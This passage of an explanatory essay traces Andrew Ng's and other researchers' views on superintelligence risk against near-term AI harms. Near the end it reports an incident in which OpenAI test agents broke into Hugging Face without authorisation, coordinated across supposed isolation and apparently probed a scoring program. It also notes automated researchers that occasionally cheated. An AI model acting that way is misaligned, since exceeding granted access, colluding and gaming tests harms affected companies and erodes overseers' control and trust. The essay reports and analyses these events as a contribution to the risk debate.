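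The examples are real, but they are all examples of one kind of rule. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the Biden administration's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. They defend the British summit's focus by arguing that international meetings usually concentrate on global threats, as climate summits do on warming rather than local air pollution. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

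Neither list of laws can show whether superintelligence has displaced other subjects. That would require evidence that governments would have done more about bias or jobs if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. They might have done less, because a minister who becomes interested in AI over the risk of extinction may then take an interest in deepfakes too.

The evidence about funding has the same gap. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funds, and that Google searches for the subject had grown or held steady. That rules out a collapse, but spending on AI as a whole was rising very quickly, and funding for ethics might have risen faster with less competition. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the long-term risk. That is a reason to check the paper's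 examples as well as its conclusion.

Some of the money that seemed to go only to superintelligence also paid for work on present harms. Conn's list of new funding for AI safety included $15 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes the centre, where Whittlestone worked, as studying issues ranging from current systems to much more advanced ones.

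### Do the two kinds of research compete?

A researcher can worry about both superintelligence and present harms but has limited time to work on them. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, accept that there may be some trade-offs. Someone concerned about bias might spend a year removing prejudiced text from a model's training data, while someone concerned about a machine escaping control might think this work did nothing to prevent that.

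Other work serves both purposes. A method for working out why a program reached a decision could help a person who has been refused a loan, and could help engineers check whether an advanced system is deceiving them. The 2016 officials thought fairness and safety were technically related, because in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have avoided it.

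In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see the two kinds of concern as disconnected. They said people concerned about the distant future should pay attention to the present, since policies and collaborations set up now could affect what happens later. People working on immediate problems could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

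Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that there were two subjects at all. They quoted Ng's Mars remark as an example of choosing problems by how certain they are, and separated that from three other things people mean by "near-term" and "long-term":

| Question | Usual "near-term" answer | Usual "long-term" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems cause the problem? | Those in use now | Much more advanced ones |
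| When do people feel the effects? | Now or soon | Far in the future |
| How well do we understand the problem? | Fairly well | Poorly |
| How large must the harm be? | Any size | Very large |

Current technology can also cause long-term harm. If courts and employers use today's biased programs for long enough, they may create inequalities that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting such problems because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp regarded them as its own. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, thought both camps could support efforts to make AI researchers care more about the social effects of their work.

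These are arguments that researchers could cooperate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether researchers do. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They counted the reliability of present systems as "safety", along with long-term risk, and matters such as bias and accountability as "ethics". They then traced who had written papers together.

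By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. They also found that 16.9% of pairs consisting of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could be linked through a chain of up to five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The gap is real but modest. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords, so many people evidently do some of each.

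Two groups can ignore each other without taking anything from each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the groups are also distant because some engineers find calls for justice hard to turn into changes to a program, whatever they think about superintelligence.

Paper counts better show whether one field has crowded out the other. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely about ethics, 2,874 purely about safety and 609 about both. Even if safety had been taking researchers from ethics, ethics still had slightly more papers. However, the collection includes two conferences devoted to ethics, which would raise the ethics total.

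In the same study, about 94% of the papers at these conferences were about neither subject, and that figure matters more for Ng's complaint. Someone who wanted more researchers to work on biased data in 2025 could try to recruit them from AI safety, but there were more than thirty times as many papers about neither subject as papers purely about safety.

### Who gains from fear, and who gains from doubt?

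"Whitewash" suggests that somebody benefits from the distraction. Critics have made this accusation more directly since ChatGPT, and Ng later made a version of it against large AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the *Nature* editorial as arguing that doomsday stories encourage investment and let a few technology executives dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru distrusted the warnings because they came from people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

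This argument has some merit. A chief executive who says the company's product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. In 2023, executives of leading AI companies signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

But many of the statement's signatories had no commercial interest in AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such warnings had caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. They also doubt that companies would choose this strategy, since frightening legislators is a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking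 safety concerns to regulators. If they were right, the company wanted to limit at least some discussion of AI's dangers.

The worry also began outside the industry. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and points out that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. This history counters the claim that technology companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they never used it afterwards.

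The opposite accusation, that doubt serves companies, has a better-known precedent. Tobacco companies spent decades telling the public that the science on smoking and cancer was unsettled, so that governments wouldn't regulate cigarettes. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives have usually played down the dangers of their products. Some technology executives have done the same with AI. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether, if an AI tried to wipe people out, they wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said current problems deserved our full attention, which is very close to Ng's argument.

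That establishes little more than an interest. In 2018 sceptics mostly made their case in articles and talks, and nobody was running advertising campaigns to spread doubt about superintelligence, as the tobacco industry had about the link between smoking and cancer. Academics had a different reason to dislike grand predictions. In 1973 a report on the field's broken promises led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for AI, and a researcher who remembered such cuts might want to keep expectations low even without a company to protect.

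Ng had business interests in both calming fears of AI and warning about job losses. Baidu was selling AI and would have suffered if the public had become afraid of it. If Ng had only wanted to protect those sales, he would hardly have told truck drivers and radiologists that AI might take their jobs, but Coursera stood to gain from that warning.

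## Who changed position as AI advanced?

We can't be sure of Ng's or Bostrom's motives, but we can check how people responded as AI improved. Someone who set the long-term risk aside only because human-level AI was far off should reconsider if it now looks close, but a shorter timeline gives no reason to reconsider to someone who thought the risk wasn't real. Etzioni told The New Yorker for *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that many of the disagreements about superintelligence "come down to what time scale you are thinking about".

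This test is useful but rough. People also change their minds because a friend persuades them or because they retire and can speak freely, and they may keep their position out of pride or financial interest. A change of mind shows only what someone now believes, which may be wrong.

People can also disagree about whether a new result brings human-level AI closer. The New Yorker reported that Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe what was in a picture. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the program merely associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. He may have been right, but someone who responds to every advance this way will never have to revise their timeline.

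The table shows the results of the test for Ng and for the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

| Person | Main reason for setting the risk aside | Should a shorter timeline matter to him? | Position since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Human-level AI was far off | Yes | Warns of catastrophe |
| Hinton | Human-level AI was far off, though he doubted people could control it | Yes | Warns of catastrophe |
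| LeCun | Machines would lack harmful drives, and engineers would add safeguards | Not much | Still dismisses the risk |
| Ng | No path from the methods of the time, and probably centuries to wait | Yes | Calls warnings of extinction science fiction |

Three of the four did what one would expect, and Ng is the exception.

### What had changed by 2026

In 2015, Ng based his technical argument on the limits of supervised learning, which needed people to label the data and produced systems that could only map one kind of input to one kind of output.

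Language models such as those behind ChatGPT mostly don't need people to label their training data. They learn by predicting the next word in a huge quantity of text, which already contains the answer. In Ng's terms, this is still a mapping from input to output, where X is the text so far and Y is the next word. But the mapping turned out to be much broader than it sounds, because a program that predicts the next word well in a legal argument, a recipe and a piece of computer code can do something useful with all three.

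Ng also noticed that AI improved more slowly once it matched people, because they could no longer supply better answers for it to copy. For some tasks, developers now avoid this limit by scoring a model's answers, for example by whether its code passes tests, and training it to score higher. The automated safety researchers that Chen and colleagues ran in 2026 worked similarly, in that they tried different methods and kept those that scored best. Their methods outperformed the human researchers' ideas. Unlike a program that predicts house prices, the automated researchers were also able to cheat, and they occasionally did.

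People had written the problems and the tests for those agents, so the result doesn't show human-level ability on all tasks. Some claims from late 2026 go much further. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had worked with the company's Claude chatbot to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof when the article was published. Apparently in response to the claim, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving".

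Many researchers expect a longer wait. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gave two combined forecasts, and the later one, for machines that can do every occupation, was 2098. Someone who prefers that date can still say that human-level AI is more than 70 years away. But the respondents hadn't seen the results of 2026, and even 2098 is much sooner than the "hundreds of years" Ng mentioned in his first interviews.

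### Bengio on why he had looked the other way

Bengio has explained his change of mind in more detail than the others. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that for most of his career he hadn't thought about how people might misuse his research, because the results seemed so far from human ability. He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI and understood the argument, but he still thought the danger would only become relevant in the distant future and believed human-level AI was "decades to centuries away".

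Because Bengio thought human-level AI was so far off, he reasoned that it would probably work quite differently from the systems in his laboratory, and that it would be hard to design safety measures for a machine nobody could describe. Ng had a very similar complaint, that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Bengio thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own research.

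When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. The program had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. Its successor, GPT-4, was better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks.

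Bengio was also struck that OpenAI had probably changed the design little and had mostly used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. He had argued in his own papers that such systems lacked some essential ingredient, and in 2015 Ng had expected human-level AI to need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Bengio now had reason to think that it might need fewer new ideas than either man had supposed.

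Bengio cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, or roughly 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence. Most of his colleagues hadn't shortened their estimates as much. In a large 2023 survey of researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, four years after the end of Bengio's range. The two forecasts may not describe quite the same thing, since neither "human-level" nor "every task" has a precise meaning.

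The shorter estimate also weakened his other reason for leaving safety research to a few specialists. If human-level AI grows out of systems that already exist, people can learn something about controlling it by studying those systems.

He also realised that bad actors could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes, and after reading more about AI safety he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had personal reasons too. Time reported that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild in his essay, and admitted that it is painful for a researcher to think that his life's work might be destructive.

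Bengio's account fits what a sceptic could say, that he had simply become frightened, but it also suggests that he was too comfortable before, when good results and a good reputation depended on not asking about the risks. He acknowledged that biases were probably still affecting him. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and set out to go through the arguments one by one. He evidently remained unconvinced, since he was still giving the same warning in a TED talk in April 2025 (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*).

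### Hinton's argument stayed the same and his date moved

Hinton is the clearest case of someone who had set the risk aside because it seemed far off. In 2015, when he was working at Google, a reporter from The New Yorker overheard him talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he didn't expect anyone to achieve AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070". He expected political systems to use it to terrorise people, and when Bostrom asked why he did the research, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

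When the reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted one of the main reasons for worrying about superintelligence when he thought it was at least 55 years away.

Geoffrey Hinton said in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* that he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. He left Google that spring, partly to talk about the threat and partly because he was 75 and wanted to retire. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

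Bengio summarises the argument Hinton gave in a talk at Cambridge that May. Computers can copy what they have learned to one another, while people have to explain it. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, so someone would have to talk continuously for six and a half years to pass on a single gigabyte, which an ordinary fast network connection can carry in seconds. If a thousand copies of a program each study something different, all of them can soon have what each one learned. Hinton concluded that a machine that learned as well as a person would quickly surpass people. The argument is sound about the speed of copying, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will build such a machine.

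His estimates of the risk are now high. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he gave a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome within 20 years. Common Dreams reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20% and thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

Hinton still makes the argument about control that he made in 2015. In an interview with the newsletter *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he again asked how many examples there are of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. In 2015 he had offered one example, a baby controlling its mother, and explained that evolution had hardwired mothers to respond. LeCun in effect expects that engineers can build similar responses into machines.

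### LeCun had less reason to change

In 2019 LeCun argued that machines would lack the drive to dominate and that engineers would build in safeguards. He had never relied mainly on timing, and he said much the same after ChatGPT's release. On 2 April 2023 he called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily", according to the New Statesman. Later that year he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Mogg reports in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

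In that interview, LeCun thought AI would take years, if not decades, to surpass human intelligence. He called the idea that a superintelligent machine would then escape human control "preposterously ridiculous", because the machine would run in a data centre and people could switch it off. He added that anyone who found a design unsafe could decide not to build it.

He also doubts that recent progress leads to human-level AI. In September 2026 the French technology outlet Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to it. If language models did turn out to be a path, he would have been wrong about the timing but could still believe that engineers would keep human-level AI under control.

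LeCun has been consistent, but he could still be wrong. Russell objected in 2019 that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any survival instinct, and this applies to the data centre as much as to the coffee robot. LeCun's advice not to build an unsafe machine also depends on its builders recognising the danger and being willing to stop. Bengio wrote in 2023 that researchers, himself included until then, were racing ahead without knowing how to make such systems safe.

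### Ng drops the dates

Ng at first seemed open to persuasion. In June 2023 he publicly asked for "a real conversation" about whether AI might cause human extinction, and added, "Honestly, I don't get how AI poses this risk". In an accompanying video, he said he respected many of the people who had signed a letter about the risk, and asked for suggestions of whom to talk to. Lang (2023) passed the request on to LessWrong readers in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*.

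Ng spoke with Hinton and Bengio that year. According to Analytics India Magazine, he and Hinton agreed that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus on the dangers to deal with them effectively. They disagreed about whether companies should pause developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Ng opposed a pause.

Ng had made up his mind by 6 December 2023, when he took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) compared AI to electricity and the internet as a technology with many uses, and complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century in the statement.

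That number is hard to reach by arguing about timing. Suppose there is one chance in ten that someone builds a superintelligence this century. For the overall risk to be one in 10 million, the chance that it then kills everyone would have to be one in a million. Even if the chance of building it is only one in a thousand, the chance of extinction afterwards would have to be one in 10,000. So Ng must have thought that a superintelligence was almost impossible to build in that time, almost certain not to destroy us, or some combination of the two.

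His figure of one in 10 million over a hundred years is about half a million times smaller than the typical researcher's answer of 5% in the 2023 survey, though the questions differed. It is also strangely precise for him, since he had argued at NIPS in 2015 that nobody could usefully forecast more than five years ahead. Hinton's 10–20% is just as hard to verify, but it doesn't require him to be nearly certain of anything.

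In the same Senate statement, Ng accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. A company with billions of dollars can afford lawyers and safety audits, but a university group that gives its model away may not be able to. A law that requires both of every developer would therefore protect the large company from a free competitor.

Ng applied this argument to SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks from large models that Newsom vetoed. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, he listed reasons why people who understand AI might exaggerate its dangers. They might want to attract attention or investment, or to sell help complying with new laws. As an example of this last motive, he said a prominent backer of the bill had a "concerning conflict of interest". He also thought some people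 began with mild warnings, received praise for them, and then felt obliged to stay consistent.

In the letter, Ng also gave a good reply to his own point about motives, writing that the motives of any particular person are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance "ultimately carry the most weight". A company's gain from a warning is a reason to check the warning, but the warning may still be true. Commercial gain also explains some people's warnings much better than others'. It is a weaker explanation for Bengio, who is a university professor, and for Hinton, who gave up a job at one of the companies that would supposedly benefit.

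In 2025 Ng added that exaggerated talk of AGI was putting young people off learning to code. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Nine days later Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports his dismay that "this wave of PR has kicked up again". He accepted that AI posed risks, including its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and said the industry had practical engineering problems to work on.

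Constantin writes that her outlet's reporting found people imitating each other rather than coordinating, though calling it a wave of PR suggests that somebody was organising it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, made the same accusation against the other side, arguing that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI.

Ng gave his fullest recent statement on 22 October 2026, at a conference in New Delhi. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that businesses talk up fears of AI for publicity, to impress investors, and to persuade governments to block cheaper rivals. His only response to the claim that AI could wipe out humanity was that it was a ridiculous one for a business to make, "because technology just doesn't work that way". He then compared AI to aviation.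 Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and he said that "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

Mars doesn't appear in the accounts of Ng's September interview or his October talk. He may still use the comparison elsewhere, but the aeroplane comparison suits his present view better because people are already flying in the aeroplane, while nobody lived on Mars in 2015 and there was nothing to fix. He has also stopped giving dates. In 2015 he wasn't worried mainly because he saw no path to a dangerous machine and thought it was probably centuries away. He now starts with the motives of the people giving the warnings, then argues that engineers will deal with problems as they arise, which is close to LeCun's position in 2019.

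Ng has changed his reasons more than his conclusion, and his new reasons may be better than his old ones. But he has become more dismissive during a decade in which AI advanced much faster than he expected. In 2015 he said AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, and now he calls the whole idea science fiction. He doesn't explain in any of these later statements what new evidence persuaded him that the danger was less real than he had thought.

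He also changed his mind about jobs. In 2015 he called unemployment the biggest challenge and said killer robots were a distraction from it. In New Delhi he said businesses talk about job loss, like the end of the world, to get attention. Earlier in 2026 he had predicted that AI would create many good engineering jobs and said he was optimistic about the job market as a whole.

### The attack on Hugging Face

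Much of the alarm in the second half of 2026 came from an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke, without authorisation, into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Investigators found that the agents had worked together as what Transformer called a "collective". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

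In 2015 Ng said that he didn't see "any path for the software we write to turn evil". The attack doesn't refute that statement taken literally, because he was talking about the software of 2015, and there is no sign that the agents' character changed or that they wished anyone harm. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Like the water program that disconnects its sensors, they seem to have been pursuing something connected with their test by means that nobody wanted. People who worried about superintelligence were already describing this kind of failure, which doesn't require a machine to turn evil, before Ng made his remark.

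Some people see the attack as an early, small loss of control, because the agents got out of the place where their operators had put them and cooperated through a channel that nobody had approved. The agents ran on computers with an off switch, as LeCun had said such systems would, but an off switch is of little use until someone knows the agents need to be stopped. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

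Ng sees the Hugging Face hack as a failure of testing and security. He said in New Delhi that "these are engineering problems to be solved", and gave OpenAI credit for taking the security of its agents much more seriously afterwards. His newsletter, The Batch, had called the incident an "accidental cyberattack from OpenAI" in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. There are good reasons for Ng's view. The agents were taking a hacking test, so it isn't very surprising that they hacked something, and a better-sealed test might have stopped them. People discovered what had happened, investigated it and published the results, and humanity was never in danger.

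Ng also objected to companies that might say "my rogue AI did it", pointing out that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it. He is right about who should pay for the damage, but a company can be responsible for a system it doesn't control, just as an owner is responsible when a dog slips its lead and bites someone.

The two readings are compatible, because if people lose control of an AI, it may well begin with a poorly isolated test. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists cyber capability and loss of control in the same paragraph, and the attack on Hugging Face fits under both. The disagreement is about what happens as agents become more capable. The comparison with aviation will look good if such incidents become rarer as companies improve their security. Aeroplanes don't find ways round repairs, so the comparison will look worse if each new generation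 of agents does.

Ng has given up one of his original objections. In 2015 he said of preventing AI from turning evil, "I don't know how to productively work on that". In October 2026 he said there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems". He would not describe this as preventing extinction, but Amodei and colleagues proposed much of the same work in 2016.
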